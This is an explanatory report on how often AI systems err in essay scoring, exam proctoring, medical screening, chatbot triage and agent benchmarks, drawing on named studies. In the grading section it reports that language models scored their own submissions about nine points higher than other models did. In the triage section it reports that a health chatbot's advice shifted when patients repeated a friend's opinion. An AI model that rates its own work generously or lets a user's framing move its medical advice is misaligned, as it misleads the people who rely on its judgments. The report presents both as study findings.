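Texas hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 a year later, The Texas Tribune reported. In spring 2024, people scored 28.2% of the 9.7 million answers, and their scores replaced those from the automated scoring engine. Some of these answers were part of a random check. Others were unusual, or had a low confidence score from a separate model that predicts whether the engine's score will match a person's.

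| | Random sample | Low-confidence answers |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers: engine matches a person | 87.1% | 72.5% |
| Short answers: two people match | 84.8% | 78.9% |
| Essays: engine two or more points off on ideas | 7–13% | 10–29% |

The confidence score identifies some, but not all, of the answers that the engine scores badly, although people also disagree more about the answers it identifies. By a rough calculation from these rates, the engine was two or more points off on about 8% of the essays where its score was final, or about 150,000 essays. Not all of these are errors, since a second pair of human readers would also have differed from the first on some of them.

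The essays that the software flags as unusual vary widely in quality. In sixth grade, it referred 2,075 essays to expert readers because the engine's score looked odd, such as when its two models gave very different scores. The readers gave 48% of these essays a zero for ideas and 7% full marks.

About 10% of all essays received an automatic zero that no one reviewed. Most of these essays had eight words or fewer, or copied at least 80% of their text from the test. Most of the zeros are probably right, but the state left them out of its agreement figures, so those figures can't show how many were wrong.

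Schools that distrust a score can ask for a person to rescore the answer. Dallas did so for thousands of tests, and about a third of the scores went up, according to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. A Texas court was not persuaded that this discredited the scoring engine, and its chief justice wrote that such questions "do not lend themselves to precise scores". The one-third figure is not the engine's failure rate, because Dallas may have picked scores that looked too low, and a second reader would have raised many of those even if a person had scored them first. Rescoring a random sample would be a fairer test.

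### A fault in Massachusetts

In 2025, a technical fault gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays on the MCAS, the Massachusetts state tests. Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that a teacher at a Lowell elementary school noticed the problem in mid-July, while districts were checking preliminary results. Three essays had scores that didn't seem to fit. When a district official reread them, one score was off by one point, another was off by two, and the third went from zero to six out of seven. The state's contractor, Cognia, rescored the affected essays, and the state says it resolved the problem in early August.

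The fault affected 1,400 essays, about one in 540. How many students were affected is unclear. The state education department said the average was one or two students in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays would be nearly ten per district.

People also score 10% of MCAS essays to check the engine. If that 10% was a random sample, the roughly 75,000 essays checked should have included about 140 of the wrongly scored ones. But ordinary disagreement can easily hide 140 bad scores. If people and the engine normally differ by two or more points on even 5% of essays, the check would find 3,750 such gaps without any fault. Searching for essays that the engine gave a zero and a person scored highly would probably have found the problem sooner than watching the average.

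### Language models as markers

A general language model can mark an answer without training on marked examples, using only the question and usually a mark scheme. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) tested this on 32,534 answers to mock GCSEs, the national exams that British pupils take at about 16. Two examiners had already marked each answer. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) gave three models 761 psychology assignments from three British universities to mark.

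| Work | Best QWK with human marks | QWK between two examiners |
|---|---|---|
| GCSE English | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| GCSE maths | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| GCSE science | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Cambridge | 0.62 | Not measured |
| Nottingham | 0.42 | Not measured |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 0.35 | Not measured |

The GCSE results look better than human marking partly because of how the comparison works. The gap between two examiners' marks includes slips by both, while the gap between an examiner and a perfectly consistent model includes only the examiner's. Fox and colleagues work for Medly AI, the company that wrote the mock exams. They picked the best model in each subject after seeing the results, and the English test had only eight questions.

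At the universities, all three models gave marks closer to the middle of the scale than human markers did. They marked assignments that people had scored below 50 about 12 points higher, and First-class assignments about 12 points lower, enough to drop a typical First into a lower class. When two assignments' human marks differed by ten points, the models' marks differed by only about three. Longer essays with broader criteria may be harder to mark than GCSE answers, but giving the models the university's full marking criteria did not improve any model's marking.

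These universities would also find it hard to copy the Texas referral system, because Corsi and colleagues found the models' stated confidence uninformative. Comparing several models wouldn't reliably reveal the errors either, because all three erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent.

*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) reports better results from a smaller test, which used handwritten papers from a computer graphics course in Saudi Arabia. On 20 papers, Claude Opus 4.6's marks differed from the human marks by an average of 0.85 out of 20. It did worst on drawings, and sometimes gave credit for answers that had the right keywords but not the right idea. The only human marker was AlGhamdi, who also taught the course.

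AlGhamdi also describes a calculus exam at ETH Zürich where researchers used a statistical filter to accept only the safest machine marks. Agreement with human markers rose from an R² of 0.85 to 0.95 (1 is a perfect fit), but people still had to mark about 70% of the items.

### Marking the same work twice

Some models give almost the same mark every time. Corsi and colleagues had each model mark 165 assignments five times, with its randomness setting at zero, and the degree class stayed the same for 87% to 99% of them. Other studies found more variation. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven models each graded the same submissions three times. All three scores matched for only 12% of submissions, though they differed by less than four percentage points on average. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models*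 (2025) found less agreement on university essays. It measured how similarly a model ranked the essays over three runs, and the result never rose above 0.42, where 1 means the same order every time.

An AI model that scores essays consistently may still score them inaccurately. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared 12 models on 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. The harshest model's scores were on average 219 points lower than the most lenient model's, although all 12 models' scores correlated with the human scores to a similar degree. Averaging several runs made a model's scores more consistent but no more accurate.

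Replacing one version of a model with another shifted scores by up to 133 points. A school that updated its software between two exams could therefore see scores fall sharply even if its pupils wrote just as well. Sunkavalli recommends having people mark 30 to 100 essays to correct for a model's harshness, then rescoring a fixed set of essays on a schedule. A set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes.

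### Flagging candidates for cheating

Remote proctoring software supervises people taking exams at home. It typically matches the candidate's face to a photo, records the webcam, microphone and screen, and flags events such as a second face, a voice or a long look away from the screen. It may flag a candidate for reading a question aloud, and it may miss a phone just below the camera's view.

Suppose 200 of the 10,000 people taking an exam cheat. If the software flags 80% of the cheats and 5% of the honest candidates (hypothetical rates), it flags 160 cheats and 490 honest people. About three-quarters of the flagged candidates are innocent because honest candidates far outnumber cheats, just as most refused passports can be genuine when forgeries are rare.

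Long exams make false flags more likely. If an honest candidate had a 0.1% chance of a false flag in each minute, independently of the other minutes, she would have about a 16% chance of at least one false flag in a three-hour exam. In practice, many of the false flags probably go to the same people, such as candidates with a tic or a noisy home. Fewer honest candidates would then get a flag than the 16% figure suggests, but those who do may get a dozen, which can look like strong evidence of guilt.

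An exam authority that reviews every flag can report the share it upholds. In the example of 10,000 candidates, perfect reviewers would uphold 160 of 650 flags, or 25%. This figure leaves out the 40 cheats the software missed. Real reviewers also make mistakes, because a video of someone looking down rarely shows what they were looking at. Testers can measure misses by asking volunteers to cheat in known ways, as the DHS laboratory did when it presented known fakes to identity checkers.

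### Help for candidates

Students also use assistants to explain their mistakes and judge their drafts. In AlGhamdi's test, 92.8% of Claude's feedback on questions where students had lost marks was accurate, so about one comment in 14 was wrong. Claude had the marking scheme, and an assistant that has to work out the right answer itself may do worse.

A student who asks an AI model to mark a draft may get false reassurance. If the errors that Corsi and colleagues found also apply to drafts, the model will overrate the weakest drafts most, and the students who wrote them have the most to lose if they stop revising too soon. The overrating could be worse if the model also helped write the draft. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* found that models scored their own submissions about nine percentage points higher than other models scored them.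 Those models wrote the submissions alone, so the effect may be smaller for work that a student wrote with a model's help.

An AI assistant's answers about test dates and rules are easier to check than its feedback on an essay, because they can be compared with official information. But the assistant may quote last year's deadline or another state's rules, and a candidate who relies on the wrong information may miss the exam.

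## How often does AI get a diagnosis or the urgency of a case wrong?

One AI program screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a doctor. In its main trial, it missed 7% of those who had the disease. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists working with AI detected 81% of breast cancers, compared with 74% for pairs of radiologists working without it. Chatbots that advise the public are harder to judge. Two groups of researchers gave chatbots the same four emergency cases, and the share of answers they counted as not urgent enough ranged from 17% to 52%. In a British experiment, people who consulted a language model were worse at naming the likely illness than people who looked it up in their usual way.

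### Screening eyes without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina, at the back of the eye, before a patient notices any loss of sight. AEYE-DS, a computer program, examines one photograph of each eye and reports whether the patient has more than mild damage, without a doctor reviewing the picture. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies in which people with no experience of retinal photography operated the camera. To establish the correct diagnosis, professionals then took a fuller set of pictures and a scan of each retina, and three expert readers voted.

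| Study | Camera | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEYE-1 | Desktop | 93% | 91% |
| AEYE-2 | Handheld | 92% | 94% |
| AEYE-3 | Handheld | 93% | 89% |

The first study's percentages imply that, of 466 patients, four had pictures the program couldn't read and another 57 had the disease. The program caught 53 of those 57, but it also flagged 35 people without the disease, so 40% of its 88 positive results were wrong. The four misses, 35 false alarms and four unreadable pictures add up to 43 failures, or 9% of patients.

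Because only 57 people had the disease, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 83% to 97%. The second study does little to narrow this range because it photographed 317 of the same people again with another camera, so the paper's total of more than 1,200 patients counts them twice. Several authors work for the company that makes the program.

The program was unable to read the pictures of fewer than 1% of patients, but the operators had up to six attempts. After three failures they gave the patient eye drops to widen the pupils, which about 12% of patients needed. A clinic that can't give the drops would probably get more unreadable pictures.

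A very low rate of pictures rejected as unreadable can also be a bad sign. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* tested a program on 686 eyes at a community health center in India. Human graders judged the pictures of 50 eyes unreadable, and 21 of those eyes had cataracts. The program rejected only four and gave a result for the rest. It missed 21% of the eyes that needed a referral, and about 25 of the 34 with macular edema, a swelling at the center of the retina. Some patients with cataracts may have received an all-clear based on a picture that an expert could not read.

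Results also differ between products and places. In 2018, IDx-DR became the first system that US regulators allowed to make this decision alone. It had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% among 900 people, according to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*. That sensitivity lies within the confidence interval for AEYE-DS, so the newer program may be no better at finding the disease. A pilot in Oslo, *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI*, found that a third system, EyeArt, had a specificity of 83.0% when detecting disease that needs a referral. At that rate, a clinic would wrongly flag about one in six patients who don't need a referral. In an independent test of eight commercial systems for Britain's National Health Service (NHS), accuracy ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%, according to pharmaphorum's *Platform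 tests commercial algorithms for NHS use for bias*.

### Do radiologists miss fewer cancers with AI?

Most retinal studies only compare the software's answer with an expert's. Researchers can test breast screening software better, because they can wait and see which women are later diagnosed with a cancer that the screening missed.

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned women to either this double reading or reading with AI support. In the AI group, a program gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) counts interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next round, or within two years. Lund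 University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the numbers of cases.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference of 11 could easily be chance, despite Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases". The ratio of the two interval cancer rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers set out to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse, and they narrowly succeeded. Radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%.

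The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but harder to interpret, because it exaggerates the drop in missed cancers. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus the interval cancers. The published figures imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, so the AI group had about 80 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Finding a tumor early can save a life, but some of the additional cancers would probably have come to light only after the two years, and a few might never have caused harm.

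False alarms still outnumber cancers in both groups, because few of the women screened have cancer. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives figures from the trial's first 80,033 participants. Radiologists with AI support recalled 2.2% of women for further tests. About two-thirds of those recalled, or 1.5% of all the women in the AI group, had no cancer.

MASAI doesn't measure how often the software fails by itself, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* comes closer, because it tested Google's system on 115,973 old mammograms from the NHS. The system had a sensitivity of 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist, and a slightly lower specificity (94.3% against 95.2%). Both sensitivities are much lower than the Swedish ones, but the British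 researchers followed the women for 39 months, so they probably counted many cancers that appeared long after the mammogram, and they scored one reader rather than two.

When the researchers installed Google's system at 12 sites for a trial run, they had to recalibrate its threshold because the new mammograms differed from the old ones. A hospital that kept the original threshold could have had quite different error rates from the published ones. Newer software also doesn't necessarily catch more interval cancers, which matter most here. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one program. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but to 44.5% of the interval cancers, about the same as before (45.0%).

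### ChatGPT Health and 60 imaginary patients

Some people consult AI chatbots before deciding whether to see a doctor. According to a 2026 KFF poll cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), 32% of US adults had used chatbots for health information in the past year. Of these, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested how well OpenAI's health assistant judges the urgency of a case. They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. They ran each of the 60 versions 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle such as a lack of insurance, and whether the patient repeated someone else's opinion of the symptoms. They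 collected all 960 responses over three days in January 2026.

The assistant had to choose one of four levels of urgency. Three physicians had decided on the right level for each vignette, or on two neighboring levels if both were reasonable. For the 30 vignettes with a single right answer, the results were:

| Right answer | Vignettes | Responses | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | 64.8% |
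| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 7.0% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 23.1% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% |

In this study, the assistant was right in 35.2% of responses for patients who could have stayed at home and recommended too much care (over-triage) in 64.8%. Most of the over-triage was advice to book an appointment, and the assistant told none of these patients to go to the emergency department. Accounts of the study give both 35% and 65% for this group. The paper's abstract is confusing because it prints 35% and 48% right after the word "failures", although both are success rates.

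Missing test results explain much of the over-triage. For patients who needed only home care, the assistant's answer was too urgent in 95.3% of responses when the vignette left out test results and in 34.4% when it included them. One patient had a sore throat and a slight fever. When his vignette included a negative test for strep, a bacterial infection, the assistant told him to stay home all 16 times. Without the test, it sent him to a doctor 13 times out of 16, often to get tested. Sending him to a doctor was an error by the study's standard, but a cautious one, and most people at home have no test results.

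The under-triage of emergencies is potentially far more serious. The 51.6% figure comes from 33 of 64 responses to four vignettes, which cover only two conditions. One was an asthma attack in a man who had used his inhaler four times without relief, and the other was diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. The assistant under-triaged the asthma in 28 of 32 responses and the ketoacidosis in five of 32. In the asthma case, it identified the buildup of carbon dioxide in the patient's blood, an early sign of failing breathing, but treated his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

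Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested the assistant on four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and all 128 responses were correct. Pooling these with the original emergencies gives an under-triage rate of 17%. Neither 17% nor 52% is the rate for emergencies in general, because the researchers didn't choose the six conditions to match the emergencies people ask about. The more useful result is that the assistant recognized dramatic emergencies but struggled with those that start mildly and get worse.

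### When a friend says it's nothing

In half of the runs, the patient repeated another person's opinion. Some remarks played the symptoms down ("My friend said it's nothing serious") and others raised a false alarm. In the vignettes with two acceptable answers, the recommended urgency shifted in 13.3% of responses when the patient made such a remark, compared with 3.3% otherwise.

Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 for a shift in recommended urgency after a friend's dismissive remark, in vignettes with more than one acceptable answer. That figure comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between vignettes, while the raw counts give about 4.5. The model's 95% confidence interval runs from 3.7 to 36.6, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The shifts went in both directions, with 21 of 40 toward less urgent care,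 and 30 of the 32 that followed a remark stayed within the acceptable range. The remarks had no significant effect on vignettes with one right answer, so the study doesn't show that they can make the assistant miss a clear emergency.

It found no significant effect of race or sex, but it was too small to rule one out. The data are consistent with an under-triage rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than the rate for white patients.

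ChatGPT also has a banner that directs people in crisis to a suicide hotline, but it appeared for only four of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. It appeared more reliably for a patient who had no method in mind than for patients who did. For one patient who had thought about taking pills, it appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette gave only his symptoms and history, and in none when the vignette added normal laboratory results.

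### OpenAI's reply and a retest

OpenAI objected to the study's method. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". A spokesperson told Medical Economics that the assistant is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that OpenAI was still improving it before a wider release. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their test was, if anything, too easy, because real users leave out symptoms and misapply good advice.

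A retest on newer models suggests that part of the problem lies in the test's format. In the original test, the assistant had to pick a letter from A to D, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 vignettes, without the variations in race, sex and so on, to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also rewrote each vignette as a patient might write it, keeping the facts the same, and let the models answer in prose. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then converted all the prose answers into letters.

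| Question | Answer | Right, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording | Prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's style | Prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |

On the unvaried vignettes used for the first row, ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one emergency of four, and its accuracy across all 60 vignettes was 80.0%, close to the newer models' 81.8%. The difference between the original 51.6% and the 16.7% in the first row therefore doesn't show that newer models have cut the error by two-thirds. All eight of the newer models' misses came from one asthma vignette, the version without test results. ChatGPT Health had also under-triaged that patient in 15 of 16 variations.

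The prose answers that counted as under-triage were all one urgency level too low, and many were less worrying than that label suggests. For the ketoacidosis patient without test results, the typical advice was to check his glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't take them. The judging models scored this as "within 24 to 48 hours", but a physician who reviewed two of these answers considered them safe. About 60% of all prose answers made the next step depend on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% included a question for the patient, but the test ended before the patient could reply.

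*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* handles conditional answers differently. Its reviewers ignored any advice that depended on symptoms the patient hadn't mentioned, and put answers with no clear time or place for care in a separate category. Under that rule, a judge would have had to assign a letter to fewer conditional answers.

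Models sometimes do better when they answer in prose. In an earlier experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues with a differently written asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 answers when it had to give a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer in prose. The two Claude models were right every time in both formats. The researchers first concluded that natural conversation improves the models' performance, but withdrew that general claim after the larger test.

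They also dispute the answer key. The three physicians in the original study agreed that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department immediately, but the reviewing physician did not. One doctor's disagreement is weak evidence that the key is wrong. But 28 of the 33 misses behind the headline figure were in this patient's case, so the figure depends heavily on who is right.

Even a fair test of one message would leave out the rest of the conversation. *CARE-Bench* also points out that such a test can't show whether a chatbot changes its advice when a patient adds a new symptom. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose scripting the patient's answers in advance, so that models can ask questions and all get the same replies.

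In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated 23 psychiatric emergencies as less urgent than they were, and expressed high confidence each time. They also expressed high confidence in 95.6% of all their answers, so a service could not have used their stated confidence to decide which cases a nurse should see.

### What happens when people use the models

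A model can identify the right answer and still fail to communicate it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios and asked what they would do if these happened at home. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right choice for each, from staying home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a person should consider.

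Bean and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use any method they liked. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they knew. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
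|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | Higher (1.76 times the odds) | No significant difference |

Even when tested alone, the models often chose the wrong level of care. Llama 3 was right in only 48.8% of cases and GPT-4o, the best of the three, in 64.7%. People in all the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was. The models alone were nearly perfect at naming conditions, so most of the failure there must have come from the interaction between the model and the person.

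About half of the loss occurred before the model made its suggestions. In conversations with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition 66% to 73% of the time, compared with about 95% when they had the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant added symptoms later.

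The rest was lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions.

The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

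These models are now old, and a newer one that asks better questions might lose less information. The participants were also healthy people acting out a script. Somebody in real pain may describe it more fully or be too frightened to describe it well. But the control group acted out the same scripts, so the acting doesn't explain why it did better at naming conditions.

### Does the advice help doctors?

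Doctors can judge a model's suggestions better than the public can, but AI improves their diagnoses less than one would expect from the models' own scores. Bean and colleagues cite two studies in which AI alone did better than doctors, whether or not the doctors used it. In one, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it. In the other, physicians who used a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than those who didn't. Doctors may reject good suggestions or accept bad ones, and over time they may lose some of their skill.

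*Augmentation or erosion* finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where software marks areas of an image. A radiologist can decide in seconds whether a marked area deserves attention, whereas a doctor checking a suggested diagnosis may have to go back over the patient's history and order more tests. In MASAI, the software also sent the riskier mammograms to a second radiologist, which helped without anyone having to be convinced that it was right.

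Clinics could also use AI to sort referrals. *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals* tested 23 language models on judging how urgently patients with suspected joint disease and similar problems needed an appointment. The best models did about as well as people had in earlier studies, although people are only moderately consistent at this. More detailed instructions improved the smaller and older models so much that the expensive ones no longer had an advantage. Fraile Navarro and colleagues saw a similar effect when they told models to reason like a frontline clinician. With that instruction, GPT-5.4 got 88.3% of the vignettes right in a single run.

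### Decisions without a doctor

AEYE-DS shows that regulators will let software make a narrow medical decision alone if its makers can measure the errors. According to Gizmodo, AI tools can now renew prescriptions in Utah. Even a routine renewal can be dangerous if the patient has developed a new condition or started another drug that makes the old one unsafe.

Showing that such a tool is safe would take many cases, as it does for a document checker. If 2% of renewal requests come from patients who should no longer take the drug, the operator would have to check about 15,000 requests to find 300 unsafe ones. If the tool renewed none of those 300, the operator could be 95% confident that it renews no more than about 1 in 100 unsafe requests.

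### How often doctors are wrong

The human error rates that researchers have measured best come from the same screening programs:

| Task | Human readers | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Mammography, Sweden (MASAI) | Two radiologists | 26% |
| Mammography, Germany | Two radiologists | 28% to 30% |
| Mammography, NHS | First radiologist, 39-month follow-up | 56% |

The German figures cover 2011 to 2016 and come from *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Some of the "missed" cancers were invisible or didn't exist at the time of the mammogram, so a miss doesn't always mean that a radiologist was careless. In an earlier study that pharmaphorum cites, human accuracy in grading retinal photographs ranged from 75% to 98%, a wider range than for the eight AI systems.

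For advice about urgency, even what counts as an error is uncertain. Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked their physician to recommend care in 15 disputed cases, and the answer matched the benchmark in only six. By the standard applied to chatbots, the physician would have failed 60% of the cases. The researchers had picked these cases because they were contentious, so 60% is not a doctor's normal error rate. But when a vignette test gives no score for doctors on the same cases, readers may assume that doctors would have got them all right.

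Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, judges that clinicians are still better than AI at real triage. That seems plausible, since a doctor can examine the patient, ask questions and notice that someone is struggling to breathe, but none of the chatbot studies above made that comparison. For someone who can't reach a doctor tonight, the relevant comparison is between a chatbot and a web search, and in Bean and colleagues' experiment the chatbot was no better.

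### Why exams, vignettes and patients give different answers

An exam question contains the facts that matter and usually a list of possible answers. Bean and colleagues gave their three models 236 medical licensing exam questions about the conditions in their scenarios. In some cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right. When a language model played the patient, it did better than real people, and its results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard.

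Vignettes are more realistic than exam questions, but their authors choose which symptoms to mention and how many patients are seriously ill. The mix of patients can change the overall failure rate even if the model stays the same. ChatGPT Health was right in about 66% of its responses to vignettes with a single right answer. Suppose that, of the people who ask it for advice, 70% could stay at home, 20% should see a doctor within weeks, 9% should see one within two days, and 1% need emergency care. With the same accuracy at each level of urgency, it would be right only about 51% of the time, mostly because it would send many people to a doctor who could stay at home. Of the 10 emergencies per 1,000 people, it would under-triage about five at the original rate of 51.6%, or about two at the retest's rate of 16.7%.

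Studies of real patients avoid these problems but have others. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage rates from 8% to 29%. The study with the lowest under-triage rate may have counted only harmful errors. Because few real patients have an emergency, a tool with a low overall rate can still perform poorly on those who do.

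Patients don't always follow the advice, either. In one study in the review, 53% of the people whom a tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours, though some may have been right to stay away. In a study by Cotte and colleagues, summarized in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions* (Cheng, 2026), an AI symptom checker reduced patients' uncertainty and led them to use health care more appropriately.

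None of the studies in the systematic review reported a serious adverse event attributed to AI triage, but the studies were too small to rule out rare ones. The study with the highest under-triage rate covered 877 assessments. Even if none of them ended in serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 1 in 290.

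## Have failure rates fallen as models became more capable?

On 26 airline customer-service tasks, a small model from 2024 failed about four times in five, while a leading model from 2026 failed about one time in five. But the number of tasks that each model sometimes passed and sometimes failed fell only from seven to five. Average accuracy has clearly risen, and errors on fixed tasks have mostly fallen. There is much less evidence that assistants have become predictable enough for a bank to tell beforehand which requests they will get right.

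### Fifteen models on the same tasks

The best comparison across model generations comes from Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton, who tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They tested the models on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks with sound answer keys and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Each GAIA task has a single answer that a program can check, but finding it may require searching the web, reading several files and reasoning through many steps.

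Accuracy on GAIA rose from 12.9% for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, to 79.2% for the most accurate agent, according to the leaderboard in Princeton University's *Benchmark*. Reliability rose more slowly. The study's dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, gives each agent an overall score that averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score across GAIA and τ-bench. Claude 3 Haiku scores lowest, at 0.69, and the best agent scores 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues found moderate reliability gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA.

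The customer-service results below, for three models, help explain the overall score. They come from Princeton University's pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
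| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| No broken rule | 35.9% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Tasks passed every time | 1–3 | 12–13 | 18–19 |
| Tasks with mixed results | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Tasks failed every time | 16–18 | 7–8 | 2–3 |

The task counts in the last three rows are calculated from the published scores, which fit three runs of each task, not the five the paper describes. The counts explain why consistency hardly changed, since Claude 3 Haiku scores high on consistency by repeatedly failing the same tasks. Its outcome consistency on GAIA is 0.84, as high as the best agents'.

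For a customer, the change is much larger than the consistency score suggests. About 15 of the 26 tasks moved from certain or likely failure to success on every run. Claude 3 Haiku succeeded every time on at most three in ten of the tasks it could do at least once, compared with nearly eight in ten for GPT-5.5. The study also lists GPT-5.2 at a medium reasoning setting, so some of the difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 may come from how long they reasoned.

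### Errors on a fixed task

On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 failed about a quarter as often as Claude 3 Haiku, which is also evidence that more capable models make fewer errors on the same tasks. With only 26 tasks, the margin of error on GPT-5.5's accuracy is roughly 15 percentage points, but that is far too small to explain the gap.

Progress on a fixed test can also stall. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to AI providers, runs a related test, *τ²-Bench: Airline*, with the same tasks, simulated customers and grading each time. On November 20, 2026, GPT-5.1 still had the top score, 80.0%, although it was about a year old. This is weak evidence of a plateau, because the company uses the test to compare providers and may not have run the strongest models. Faulty answer keys could also hold the scores down.

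None of these tasks is as easy as a balance inquiry, and good figures are hard to find for requests that models nearly always get right. Researchers tend to move on once a test becomes too easy. Princeton University's *HAL*, for example, declares a benchmark called CORE-Bench solved. But a bank would want to know whether the failure rate on an easy request has dropped from 1% to 0.5%. An 80% chance of detecting that drop would require about 4,700 trials of each model.

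### Do models know when they are wrong?

Calibration improved more than any other measure of reliability in the table except rule-following, but part of the improvement follows from higher accuracy alone. An agent that always reported 90% confidence would score 0.30 for calibration at 20% accuracy and 0.90 at 80% accuracy, even though its confidence would never distinguish its successes from its failures. Those scores are close to the actual ones for Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5, respectively. The agent's Brier score would rise from 0.35 to 0.83 for the same reason. This also affects the overall reliability score, because the Brier score accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between the worst agent and the best.

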